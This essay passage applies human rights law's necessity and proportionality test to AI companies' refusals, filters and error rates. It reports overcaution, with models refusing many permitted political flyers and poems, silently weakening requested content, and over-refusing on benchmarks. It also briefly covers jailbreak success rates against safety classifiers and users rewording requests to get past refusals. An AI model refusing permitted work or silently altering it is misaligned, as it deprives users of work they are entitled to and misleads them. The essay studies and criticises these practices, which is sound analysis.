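For political speech, the competence objection is an argument against refusing. The test requires a direct connection between the speech and a threat. A company that cannot tell whether a poem would cause a riot in Bangkok cannot show that connection, so it should write the poem rather than use its ignorance as a reason to treat the subject as "sensitive".

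### Incitement to hatred

The Covenant requires states to restrict some speech. Under Article 20(2), they must prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 20(1) requires them to prohibit propaganda for war by law as well.

Benesch describes Articles 19 and 20 as a floor and a ceiling for restrictions, and she wants companies to use both. On her approach, a company that follows the Covenant has a duty to refuse incitement. The wording of Article 20 does not create that duty, because a company cannot prohibit anything "by law". The Guiding Principles are a better basis, because under them companies should avoid contributing to discrimination and violence against people.

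Article 20(2) by itself gives a company neither a duty nor a new permission to restrict incitement. Article 19(3) already allows restrictions that protect the rights of others, which incitement threatens. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that any restriction under Article 20 must also meet the conditions of Article 19(3), so a state that bans incitement still has to show that its ban is precise and necessary. Article 20(2) does establish that preventing incitement is a legitimate aim, so a company that refuses a request for incitement need not argue that point.

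Deciding what counts as incitement is much harder. The Rabat Plan of Action, which grew out of a project the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights launched in 2012, proposes that states consider six factors before treating speech as a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is. Benesch thinks the plan needs adapting for online moderation because removing a post usually comes too late once mass violence is imminent. Intent is also hard to discern, since the person who writes a post and the person who shares it may want different things.

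An AI company knows even less than a social network about most of these. Suppose a user asks for a speech that calls a neighbouring people vermin and urges a crowd to drive them out. The company can judge the words, but it may not know whether the user is a radio host in a divided town or a novelist writing a villain. Nobody has heard the speech yet, so it has no audience or extent. The company can refuse when the user reveals a real target and crowd. Without such signs, it would be guessing about the risk of violence, which distinguishes incitement from hateful language.

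Companies also restrict speech that falls well short of incitement. OpenAI's ban on hateful content covers insults and slurs, even if they don't urge anyone to act, and protects groups that Article 20(2) does not name, such as disabled people. Kaye argued in 2019 for reading the article to protect more groups, but that reading would still require incitement. He accepted that a company might ban a slur that human rights law would not restrict, provided it explained the difference in advance.

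A different treaty, the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred". A company could cite this to justify a wider ban. Benesch gives the convention less weight because it is not among the texts that companies should follow at a minimum under the Guiding Principles. The committee that oversees the convention also wants criminal penalties to meet the conditions of legality, proportionality and necessity.

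The prohibition of propaganda for war may suit an AI company's rules better than a social network's. According to Benesch, it concerns wars of aggression, and the drafters had in mind the "repeated and insistent expression of an opinion" meant to build hatred between peoples. A social network sees such a campaign one post at a time, while an AI company may see one customer request a month's worth of articles portraying a neighbouring country as an enemy. The company could then recognise the repetition before anyone publishes the articles.

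### When a government is behind the policy

A company's stated aim may not be its real one. Governments have learned to ask social networks to remove posts for breaking the networks' own rules, which lets governments avoid citing a law or going to court. Benesch describes government "Internet Referral Units" that send such requests, and quieter bargaining in which officials promise to overlook antitrust concerns, or threaten to hold the company liable or block its service. Because a company's rules usually apply worldwide, a post removed under them may disappear everywhere, not just in the country that objected.

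An AI company can adopt a government's restrictions without being asked to. The Oversight Board notes that many model companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, tell users not to violate local laws. If a company applied that clause literally, every law against insulting a ruler would become part of its usage policy.

Principle 23 of the Guiding Principles says companies should obey applicable law but "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" when the law conflicts with them. This gives a company reason to demand a written order, read it narrowly, challenge it in court where possible, and confine any restriction to the country concerned. The principle does not tell the company to break the law. In 2020, Facebook blocked access in Thailand to a group with a million members that criticised the king, and announced that it would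 challenge the government's order. Douek considers resisting obvious state abuse the most valuable use companies can make of human rights law.

An AI company can confine a restriction to one country with a filter or system instruction that depends on the user's location. Training is much less suitable, because the same model normally serves users everywhere. When a user in Australia asks for a flyer against the Thai king, Thai law usually creates no conflict for the company to resolve. If the company still fears for its staff or sales in Thailand, it should give that as its reason for the restriction rather than claim to be neutral about all world leaders.

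Outsiders can look for two signs that a refusal has more to do with a government than with the company's own aims. A company that really wants to stay out of politics should treat every leader alike, so the gap in refusals between restrictive and permissive countries is a reason for suspicion. A change in refusals soon after a new law or a meeting with officials is another. Neither is proof, because a model may have absorbed the pattern from censored training data.

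Records from inside the company would be better evidence. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to use. It also wants refusal notices to tell users whether the cause was a law, the company's policy, a formal government request or informal pressure, and which country was involved. Social media offers a partial precedent. The Board advised Meta to count government requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. In 2024, also on the Board's advice, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because of a government request.

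An AI company would find it harder to give an accurate notice, because the model's explanation of its output is unreliable. The company would have to tie the notice to a specific filter or instruction whose origin it had recorded. For behavior that comes from training, it could publish the instructions it gave to the people or models that scored the answers, and the reason for each instruction. An auditor could then check whether a rule against mocking the president came from customer complaints or from a call with his office.

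Such records would miss any pressure that didn't come as a request. If a company trained its model to avoid criticising the president because it feared losing its licence, it could truthfully report that the government had made no request.

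## Necessity and proportionality in a single decision

A company with a permitted aim, such as protecting someone's reputation, can still refuse more than that aim requires. Under the last condition of the Article 19 test, a restriction must serve its aim, use the mildest means that works, and do more good than harm. Lawyers check these points in that order, and a restriction that fails any of them is unjustified.

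### The version for governments

Courts in many countries follow nearly the same steps when a law limits a constitutional right. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, focuses on the middle step, necessity, where most of the difficulty lies. Germany's Constitutional Court treats a law as necessary if the legislature had no equally effective option that would have limited the right less. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, similarly expects the legislator to choose the means of advancing the law's purpose that limits the right least.

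Almost any law can fail the necessity test when the test is read strictly. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packets, but Bilchitz points out that a public advertising campaign might have worked at least as well while burdening manufacturers less. He quotes the American judge Harry Blackmun's remark that only an unimaginative judge would fail to think of something "a little less 'drastic'". But because the test only counts alternatives that are "equally effective", governments can dismiss nearly all of them as slightly less effective.

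Bilchitz's solution is for the judge to list the realistic options, consider how well each would serve the aim and how much each would burden the right, and then compare the results. Purists dislike this because it involves some weighing before the final step of the proportionality test. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, report that legal philosophers still disagree about the structure of the test, including whether a government must find the least intrusive means or only a less intrusive one.

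### What changes when a company decides

A government has to show that a restriction protects, or is likely to protect, the interest at stake. This is often harder for a company, because it controls only its own product. If an assistant declines to write a flyer, the user can write it themselves in ten minutes. A refusal achieves more when the task needs skill that the user lacks and can't easily get elsewhere, as with a recipe for nerve gas.

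Benesch makes the related point that deleting a post on a social network prevents little harm, because people have usually read it by then and the author can post it again. An AI company can act before anyone reads the text, but its users can reword a request until the model complies. Benesch agrees with Aswad that companies should measure whether their restrictions work or only push harmful speech onto smaller platforms. An AI company would need to know how many users turn to an open-weight model with fewer safeguards after it refuses them. It could at least count how many reword the request and succeed, which no outsider can do.

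The search for milder means changes more, because a company cannot jail anyone but has many tools that a legislature lacks. Kaye lists several that social networks already used in 2018, including blocking a post in one country only, adding a warning, setting an age limit and cutting off advertising income. Benesch adds limits on forwarding messages and short suspensions, or "time-outs". These options make the necessity step harder for a company to pass, since each milder measure it hasn't tried is a reason to doubt that the refusal was necessary.

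Milder measures cost money, however. Paragraph 44 of Kaye's report accommodates this by allowing for a platform's size, structure and function. Sander's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* likewise treats platform characteristics and local context as parts of the necessity analysis. OpenAI or Google can write accurate legal warnings for forty countries, but a firm with five employees cannot. A needless refusal also does more harm on a larger platform because it affects more people. Function matters too, so a maths tutor for children can reasonably use blunter limits than a general assistant.

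A company's refusal usually harms the user much less than a prison sentence would, especially if another model will do the task. This matters when weighing gain against loss, but a refusal that serves no purpose fails the test before that stage, so a company can't defend it by arguing that the inconvenience is small.

Kaye demands less proof from companies than from governments. He says governments must demonstrate necessity twice, when they adopt a law and when they apply it to particular speech. In paragraph 47 he wants companies to publish data and examples that show how they identify a violation, judge its severity and choose a response. They should also explain when they use warnings, age limits or other lighter measures. Outsiders could then judge whether the restrictions are narrow. He does not say that a company must allow the speech if it cannot prove its case.

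Courts have loosened the burden of proof for governments. Bilchitz cites Canada's Supreme Court, which accepts that policy rests partly on conjecture and fragmentary knowledge, and an Israeli judge who wanted the challenger to name a specific milder alternative. Bilchitz objects that presuming in the government's favor lets judges avoid examining the alternatives. The objection applies more strongly to an AI company, because its users can't see which filters and settings it could have used. If a user can show that the system refused a request, the company should have to explain why no milder measure would have worked.

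### Bilchitz's test for business

Bilchitz (2021) makes the fullest attempt to fit proportionality to business. In *A Balancing Act*, a chapter of his book on the duties of business, he keeps four stages (purpose, suitability, necessity and balancing) and applies them to corporate actions that infringe people's rights.

Two reviews of Bilchitz's *Fundamental Rights and the Legal Obligations of Business* describe the purpose stage differently. According to Friedman (2023), a company must have acted for a significant public policy goal. Hughes (2024) describes a test that weighs the harm to rights against corporate interests such as profit. Bilchitz's own summary of the chapter is closer to Hughes, since it mentions balancing individuals' interests against "the interests of the corporation". An AI company that feared losing a ministry's contract could not use that fear to justify harming rights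 on Friedman's reading, whereas Hughes's would take the possible loss into account but might give it little weight.

The balancing also includes the company's own freedom. In *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?*, Bilchitz (2026) derives this freedom from the people behind the company and gives it less weight than a human being's. Friedman doubts that judges should weigh such claims between private parties without legislation to guide them, and says the book does little to defend the idea.

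The four stages suit actions much better than failures to act. Bilchitz's example is Herceptin, a breast cancer drug that Roche sold in South Africa in 2017 for about $40,000 a year, far more than many patients could pay. Roche may never have considered whether it had a duty to supply them, so there may be no purpose to examine. Roche could also have helped in many ways, from free treatment to a discount, so there is no single omission to test.

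Bilchitz therefore proposes seven steps for duties to help. The assessor establishes how badly people need help, which actions would meet the need, and how much of it the state can provide. The assessor then asks whether the company's line of business makes it especially able to help and, if not, what a fair share would be among companies in general. The last two steps are to find an option that helps substantially and imposes a tolerable burden, and to weigh the benefit against that burden. For Roche, Bilchitz concludes that the company should lower its price rather than give the medicine away, because it must remain able to make money.

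AI companies face cases involving both omissions and actions. A model that writes clumsy satire in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, probably reflects an omission, since this can happen without anyone at the company deciding against Khmer satire. The seven steps might lead the company to share the cost of better Khmer data with universities and other developers. A refusal that follows from a rule is an action, so the four stages apply. Outsiders can check whether a company is passing off such a refusal as a gap in its model's abilities. If the model writes a flyer against King Charles but refuses to write the same flyer against another king, the refusal is not due to a lack of ability.

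### From a full answer to a ban

An AI company has at least seven ways to respond to a request. The table shows what each would mean for a flyer criticising a monarch and for a school debate in which a pupil has to argue against a minority's rights.

| Response | Flyer | School debate |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The finished flyer | The strongest arguments and a speech |
| Answer with context | The flyer and a warning about local law | The arguments and the main evidence against them |
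| Partial or high-level answer | The flyer without one unproved accusation | An outline, but no speech |
| Age limit | The flyer for adults only | The arguments for older pupils only |
| Refusal with reasons | No flyer, and the rule that explains why | No arguments, and the rule that explains why |
| Silent alteration | A polite leaflet in place of the protest | Weak arguments that the model presents as the best |
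| Account ban | No further use of the assistant | No further use of the assistant |

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but the order can change. An age limit still allows adults access, but it may force them to prove their age and give up some privacy. Silent alteration gives the user more text than an open refusal, but it is usually worse because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. Even added context can be a burden if it is preachy and attached to every joke.

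OpenAI has measured what happens when a model moves from refusals towards partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which it published in August 2025, describes how the company had earlier trained its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This worked badly for questions that a student and an attacker might ask in the same words. One of OpenAI's examples is a technical question about igniting fireworks. The new method judges the answer instead. During training, each answer receives a score for helpfulness, h, and a score for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

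r = h × s

Suppose a full set of instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Multiplying them gives a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which gives the same reward. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous quantities might score 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.54, so the model learns to give that kind of answer. A completely unsafe answer has a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

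OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3, and ran a controlled experiment on two versions of one model that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, the new method made answers safer, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were substantially more helpful. This is good evidence that many of the old refusals were unnecessary under Article 19, since a milder response protected people at least as well.

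Because the method takes the company's safety policy as given, it can find the most helpful answer that a rule allows but can't show that the rule is necessary. Bilchitz warned in 2014 that judges cannot "optimise" rights as an economist optimises profit, because rights have no common unit. OpenAI scores both helpfulness and safety, but its safety score measures compliance with its own policy, and neither score measures what a political movement loses without its flyer. GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, still refused to write many of the Oversight Board's flyers and poems. A partial answer is milder than a refusal only if the user can tell that something is missing.

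### A flyer against a king

Suppose a user asks for a flyer that calls people to a peaceful march against the king of Thailand. The user wants it to accuse him of spending too much public money, shielding generals who fired on protesters, and buying a hotel with money meant for a hospital. The user gives no source for the hotel claim.

If the company's aim is to protect the king's reputation, a refusal serves that aim only for the hotel claim, if at all. The other two complaints concern how he uses his office, and heads of state have to tolerate such criticism. The model could write the flyer, leave out the hotel claim and tell the user that the claim needs a source. A complete refusal is unnecessary because this would protect the king just as well. It is harder to decide whether the partial answer is proportionate. One reasonable assessor would omit the claim, because the user can add it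 himself if he has evidence. Another would include it as an allegation, because protesters often can't prove what a palace keeps secret.

The company might instead want to protect the user. Thai law punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. A refusal protects a user in Australia only if he later travels to Thailand, and a short warning is enough to address that risk. A user in Bangkok faces a real danger, but a warning still leaves him free to decide and gives him information that a bare refusal might not.

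Reasonable people can disagree about the user in Bangkok. One assessor would warn him and write the flyer, since a Thai dissident probably understands the risk better than a company in California does. Another would explain the law and discuss peaceful protest in general terms but decline to write a document that could put him in prison. The case for writing it seems stronger the more the danger comes from a law that would be hard to justify under Article 19, because a company that refuses helps such a law silence people. But an assessor who gives more weight to the ten years the user could lose is also applying the test correctly.

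The company should have to support its choice with evidence, for instance that users ignored warnings and that police arrested them over flyers its model had written. Without such evidence, it is only guessing that refusing keeps people safe. Replacing the protest flyer with a leaflet about "national dialogue" fails the test whatever the aim, because an open refusal would protect the king and the user equally well without misleading anyone. A ban fails the test even more clearly.

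### A school debate

A sixteen-year-old who has to argue against adoption by same-sex couples in a school debate asks for five arguments and an opening speech. The company wants to protect gay people, including any gay pupils in the room, from discrimination.

A refusal probably would not serve this aim. The school has chosen the motion, the debate will take place anyway, and the pupil can find speeches online that are cruder than anything a careful model would write. But campaigners can pretend to be pupils, and a model can supply them with as much polished material as they request. The company would need some evidence of how often this happens before refusing real pupils for that reason.

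The model has milder options than refusing outright. It can leave out the false and demeaning claim that gay men are a danger to children and still present arguments from religious tradition or from a belief that children need a mother and a father. It can also mention that research has generally found that children of same-sex couples do about as well as others. Refusal therefore fails at the necessity step. It would also do badly in the final weighing, because the pupil couldn't prepare and his opponents would learn less from the debate.

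Assessors could still disagree about the unrequested evidence. A teacher might object that rebutting the speech is the other team's job, and that the model would be taking sides if it gave the other team no such help. Someone worried about misinformation would answer that a sixteen-year-old may believe the arguments he receives. Assessors could also disagree about whether to write the full speech. A finished speech can go straight onto social media, which is a reason to stop at an outline, but writing a persuasive speech may be the point of the exercise. Some people would also find the argument about mothers and fathers insulting to families without both, but Article 19 protects opinions that offend, so that objection alone is a weak reason to omit the argument.

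In both cases the test rules out a flat refusal, a silent alteration and a ban, but allows fuller or more cautious answers.

### Holocaust denial and election interference

That remaining choice is part of what Douek criticises. She would judge the test by whether it makes a company's lawyer adopt a policy they would not have adopted anyway. It does so for a company that refuses the flyer, but probably not for one choosing between plain arguments and annotated ones. Douek accepts that human rights law gives clear answers to easy questions, but thinks companies need the most help with hard ones, where several answers are compatible with the law.

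One of her examples is Holocaust denial. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied the Holocaust. In its 2011 general comment, however, the Committee said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Aswad thought the 2011 position could have helped Facebook defend its long-standing decision to leave Holocaust denial online. In late 2020 Facebook and Twitter banned such content, as YouTube had already done. Douek asks whether the reasons for stopping a state from imposing an official history apply to a company that neither prosecutes deniers nor prevents research.

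The necessity and proportionality steps resolve some requests to an AI model about Holocaust denial. A history pupil who asks what deniers claim should get an explanation and the evidence against those claims, because a refusal would obstruct the study of antisemitism and protect nobody. A request for a pamphlet presenting denial as fact is harder. One assessor would call the pamphlet false history, which Article 19 does not generally allow states to punish. Another would call it an attack on Jews that makes discrimination more likely. Listing milder means cannot resolve this disagreement about the harm, and neither can the Committee's statements, which concern criminal punishment rather than a model's refusal.

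Douek's other example is election interference. Article 19 does not exclude statements merely because they are false. It also protects expression across borders, so a government may not ban political speech just because it is foreign, but the government may require people to disclose who they are. She says the difficulty is deciding how much coordination turns a campaign into manipulation, and that no legal system yet has a good answer.

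An AI company would face this problem when a user asks its model to write many letters to newspapers. If 300 members of a pensioners' group will each sign one, the model should help, wherever the user lives. If the user wants 300 letters from voters who don't exist, the letters would deceive readers about who is speaking, and the model could offer one honest letter instead. But suppose twenty real people want letters that don't look alike, so that editors won't notice the campaign. The test rules out a refusal based on the user's nationality, but it doesn't show how much disguise is acceptable.

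### Blocking speech before publication

Legal systems also disagree about whether anyone may block speech in advance. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about insults against an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one the court has found unlawful, and in some circumstances equivalent ones, with the help of automated tools. Douek takes the ruling to mean that European law can permit automated filters and may sometimes require them.

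Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most Latin American states, forbids prior censorship and lets states impose liability only after publication, apart from a narrow exception that protects children at public entertainments. It does not allow the balancing that European courts carry out. Dvoskin, in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, concludes that Article 19 of the Covenant is compatible with both systems, so it can't settle whether a social network should screen posts before they appear.

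The split affects AI companies even more, because a model always responds before publication. The disagreement about the king's hotel reflects the same split. A company that modelled its rules on the American Convention would write the accusation and leave the king to sue, while one that followed the European approach could leave it out if that was proportionate. A company with users in both Mexico and Austria can defend either policy under Article 19, but it can't claim that the article requires the one it chose.

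The comparison is limited because the American Convention restrains states, which can keep a statement from the public entirely. If a model leaves a sentence out of a flyer, the user can still type it in and publish the flyer. Omitting the hotel claim is therefore much less serious than censorship by a court, and a company could reasonably leave it out even in a country that forbids prior restraint.

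### What reasons can do without one right answer

Douek thinks open, structured reasoning has value even when it doesn't determine the result. She quotes the American judge Stephen Breyer on making the "calculus behind an opinion explicit" so that people can criticise it.

Explicit reasons can constrain a company because they also apply to other cases. If it refuses the Thai flyer because the user might go to prison, it should treat similar requests the same way in countries with equally harsh laws. Explicit reasons also contain factual claims that critics can check, whereas simply calling the flyer "inappropriate" does not. If the company says that warnings don't work, for example, a researcher can ask for the figures.

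Some experimental evidence suggests that the form of the reasoning affects the result. *Necessity or balancing* compared policy decisions that people made under different parts of the proportionality test. People protected rights more when asked whether a less restrictive means existed than when asked to weigh benefits against harms. The experiment concerned public policy, so companies might respond differently, but it supports requiring them to list their alternatives before weighing benefits against harms.

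A company could write a sophisticated argument for whatever it already wanted to do. Hughes quotes Bilchitz's own fear that companies will use complexity as a "fig leaf" and claim that they simply see their duties differently. Douek also warns against crediting companies for the bare minimum of explanation. Hughes replies that some vagueness can help, because more companies and governments may accept a flexible standard than a strict one.

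That trade is worth making only if outsiders can hold companies to what they write. An AI company cannot write a justification for each of the millions of requests its model answers, but it can publish its reasoning for a rule. For a rule on flyers against monarchs, it could state its aim, the milder responses it tried and the evidence that they failed. If its next model wrote a flyer against one king but refused to write one against another in the same circumstances, anyone could compare the refusal with the published reasons.

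## Judging a system by its error rates

Published reasons help outsiders criticise a rule, but a filter can still block a poem that the rule allows. A company that handles millions of requests a day will make many such mistakes, however carefully it writes its rules. Lawyers developed the Article 19 test for single decisions, such as Marques's conviction, but a company using a filter makes decisions in bulk and knows in advance that some will be wrong.

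### Choosing which mistakes to make

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, but missed mask advertisements that scammers kept running. Douek (2021) uses this case in *Governing Online Speech* to argue that mistakes are certain on a large platform, so the company has to choose which kind to make and how many. With the tools it had, Facebook could reduce false positives (blocked volunteers) only by accepting more false negatives (missed scammers), and vice versa.

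In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, excluding spam and fake accounts, or about 1.1 million a day. If 99% of those decisions were right, it would still have made about 11,000 mistakes a day. Breaking the company up would not help much, because people would post as much as before and the mistakes would be spread over more firms.

The older approach treats every post as a separate legal case. Douek calls it "posts-as-trumps", after the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a right trumps ordinary considerations of public benefit. American free-speech law goes further and errs mostly in one direction, tolerating a good deal of harmful speech to avoid silencing protected speech. Douek thinks a social network that did the same would soon fill with spam.

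She also shows that companies already choose which errors to accept, usually in private. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, has described how staff tested draft rules on random samples of posts and counted the false positives. Facebook spent almost a year on its ban on white nationalism, largely to find out what other speech the ban would catch. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, was unusually open about a tool that detects known images of child abuse. It let each customer decide how closely a picture had to match a known image. Even for detecting child abuse, the most sensitive setting is not clearly the best, because too many false alarms would slow down the investigators who read the reports.

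When human moderators went home during the pandemic, the large platforms relied more on automation and warned that they would remove more posts by mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that usually criticises automated moderation, praised them for saying so and asked them to make the change temporary. Douek concludes that candour can make errors easier to accept. One group's reaction in an emergency is weak evidence for that, but companies had rarely been so candid before.

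### Ten million requests a day

The base rate is the share of all requests that break the rule. A filter's false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of forbidden requests that it lets through.

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1% of them break a rule. That makes 10,000 bad requests and 9,990,000 good ones. The company can run its filter at a strict setting, which catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good ones, or at a looser setting, which catches 85% and wrongly blocks 0.25%.

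| Result per day | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests stopped | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| Bad requests missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Good requests blocked | 49,950 | 24,975 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 84% | 75% |

At the strict setting about five in six blocks are mistakes, although the filter is right about 99.5% of good requests. The reason is that good requests outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so a tiny share of them is still a large number. In general, if b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, then

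share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

The result depends heavily on b. If 1% of requests broke the rule, only 34% of the strict filter's blocks would be mistakes. If 0.01% did, the figure would be 98%. A company that buys a filter tested on an equal mix of good and bad requests will therefore see a much higher share of mistaken blocks among real users than the test showed.

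The strict setting wrongly blocks 49,950 good requests a day and misses 500 bad ones, while the looser setting wrongly blocks 24,975 and misses 1,500. The looser setting therefore avoids 24,975 wrongful blocks but misses 1,000 more bad requests. It is better only if a missed bad request is less than about 25 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

### What a missed request costs

The proportionality test applies to that ratio. A company that chooses the strict setting has in effect decided that one miss is at least as bad as 25 wrongful blocks, even if nobody there said so.

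For instructions to make a nerve gas, a ratio in the thousands is easy to defend. The company has to multiply the harm by its probability, and most people who slipped past the filter would never hurt anyone, but the harm could be enormous. For a crude poem about a private person, 25 already seems high. If the company has no legitimate aim in blocking satire of a president, letting that satire through does no harm that the Article 19 test recognises, so c is zero and having no filter is better than either setting. Under Kaye's version of the test, the company could not raise c just because an advertiser dislikes political jokes.

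The numbers also help show whether a milder measure would work. Suppose the company sends everything the strict filter flags to a slower, more careful model, which releases 80% of the good requests and 2% of the bad ones. Wrongful blocks fall from 49,950 to 9,990, while bad requests stopped fall only from 9,500 to 9,310. The strict filter alone would be preferable only if a miss were more than 210 times as harmful as a wrongful block. For most rules it isn't, so a company that could afford the second check would struggle to call the single filter necessary.

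A company can also make each wrongful block less harmful, for instance by giving a partial answer or letting the user explain the request. If that halved the harm, the company could justify the strict setting with a ratio of about 12 instead of 25.

Nobody can measure c the way they measure a false positive rate. Douek does not want to commit to a formula, and she recalls the American judge Antonin Scalia's complaint that weighing such interests is like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. But any company that sets a filter strikes some balance between the two errors. If it publishes the settings it considered and the error rates of each, a critic can work out roughly what ratio it used and object that it overstates the danger of, for example, a rude poem.

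### What companies have measured

Anthropic has published figures for filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one version on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

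*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that refused 0.05% of real traffic. It runs a low-compute check on every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, much like the second check in the example. This large improvement within a year suggests that companies may soon be able to avoid error rates they could once call unavoidable.

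At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. Some of them may be correct, so the filter wrongly blocks at most 0.05% of traffic. But requests for help with such weapons are presumably very rare. If there were 100 a day, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes, many of them probably affecting biology students and chemists. That may still be proportionate given what is at stake, but the same error rate would be much harder to defend in a filter for bad language.

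In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024. He put these removals at less than 1% of what people posted and wrote that one or two in every ten may have been mistakes. That 10–20% is the share of removals that were wrong, so it is comparable to the 84% in the example, not the 0.5%. On that estimate, wrongful removals were less than 0.2% of all content, but if "millions" means at least two million, Meta was making 200,000 or more mistakes a day.

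Meta responded by limiting proactive automated enforcement to illegal content and the most serious violations, waiting for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, and requiring its systems to be more confident before they removed anything. In May 2025 it reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. This is the trade-off Douek describes, and Meta made it for billions of users without publishing the ratio it accepted between the two kinds of error.

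Benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also show the trade-off. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues collected 80,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts generally refused a larger share of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) paired 500 prompts that experts had written to extract dangerous help with harmless versions of the same prompts, and scored each model from 0 to 100 for risk and for over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 and almost zero, and OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 5. Although o1 refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude with only a slightly higher risk score, someone concerned mainly with preventing dangerous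 help might still prefer Claude.

These benchmark scores can't serve as the false positive rates in the example. The researchers chose prompts close to the line between safe and dangerous, whereas most people ask for things like recipes and help with emails. A model can wrongly refuse a fifth of the hard cases and still refuse very little of its daily traffic. The benchmarks also test the whole model, so their scores include refusals that come from training as well as from separate filters.

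### Who receives the errors

A system can treat groups of users very unequally and still have a low average error rate. Suppose 2% of the requests in the example are in Khmer, and the strict filter wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It could block only 0.41% of harmless requests in other languages and still average 0.5%. Khmer speakers would be 12 times as likely to have a harmless request blocked, but the published average would not show this.

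Researchers have found similar disparities in real tools. *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* (Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the mistakes of Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", fall unequally on different racial groups. Part of the problem is that people label the examples a classifier learns from and pass on their own errors and biases. Dai and colleagues cite more recent audits in which the filters around language models were more likely to wrongly flag content about people's identity. They also cite an audit which found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged violence in television shows too readily, judged by the shows' age ratings.

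Error rates can vary by subject as well as by language. Anthropic's own tests found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused well under 1% of harmless requests, but it refused 59% of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems about restrictive places. Both figures can be right, because very few everyday requests are for things like a flyer against a king. If a company published only the general rate, the model would look almost free of error even though it often refused protesters' requests.

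Errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. If they were random, someone who sent ten harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 20 days at the strict setting. But a filter tends to make the same mistake on similar requests, so a novelist writing about a bombing may be wrongly blocked every day, while most users never are.

Equal treatment needs a definition because measures of it can conflict. If two groups break a rule at different rates and a filter has the same false positive and false negative rates for both, a larger share of its blocks will be mistakes in the group that breaks the rule less often. The false positive rate is the better measure for freedom of expression because it gives the chance that someone who has followed the rule will be blocked anyway, and that chance should not depend on the person's language or religion.

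### The person behind the percentage

Article 19 gives its rights to "everyone", and the UN Human Rights Committee expects a state to justify each restriction individually. On that view, a government could not defend Marques's imprisonment by showing that it rarely jails the wrong journalist. Similarly, a poet whose request was wrongly blocked does not benefit from the thousands of bad requests that the filter stopped, and it seems odd to say that the company respected his right on average.

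Douek replies that no legal system guarantees a correct decision. Courts convict some innocent people, and rules such as the burden of proof determine how many. She quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that a procedure designed to make some errors will often make fewer than one that in theory makes none. Her favourite example of success is the spam filter. It regularly hides legitimate email, which once worried civil liberties groups, but nearly everyone now accepts these errors because the filter keeps their inbox usable.

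The reply works against anyone who demands perfection, but it is weaker as a defence of filters, because a court that convicts an innocent person has at least heard the case. Social networks also have more need to moderate than chatbots do, since unwanted posts crowd out other people's, while a satire written in a private chat does not. An AI company can often choose not to filter political writing at all, and then it has no filtering errors to justify. Douek's argument is strongest for AI companies where they have a good reason to screen requests, as with weapons.

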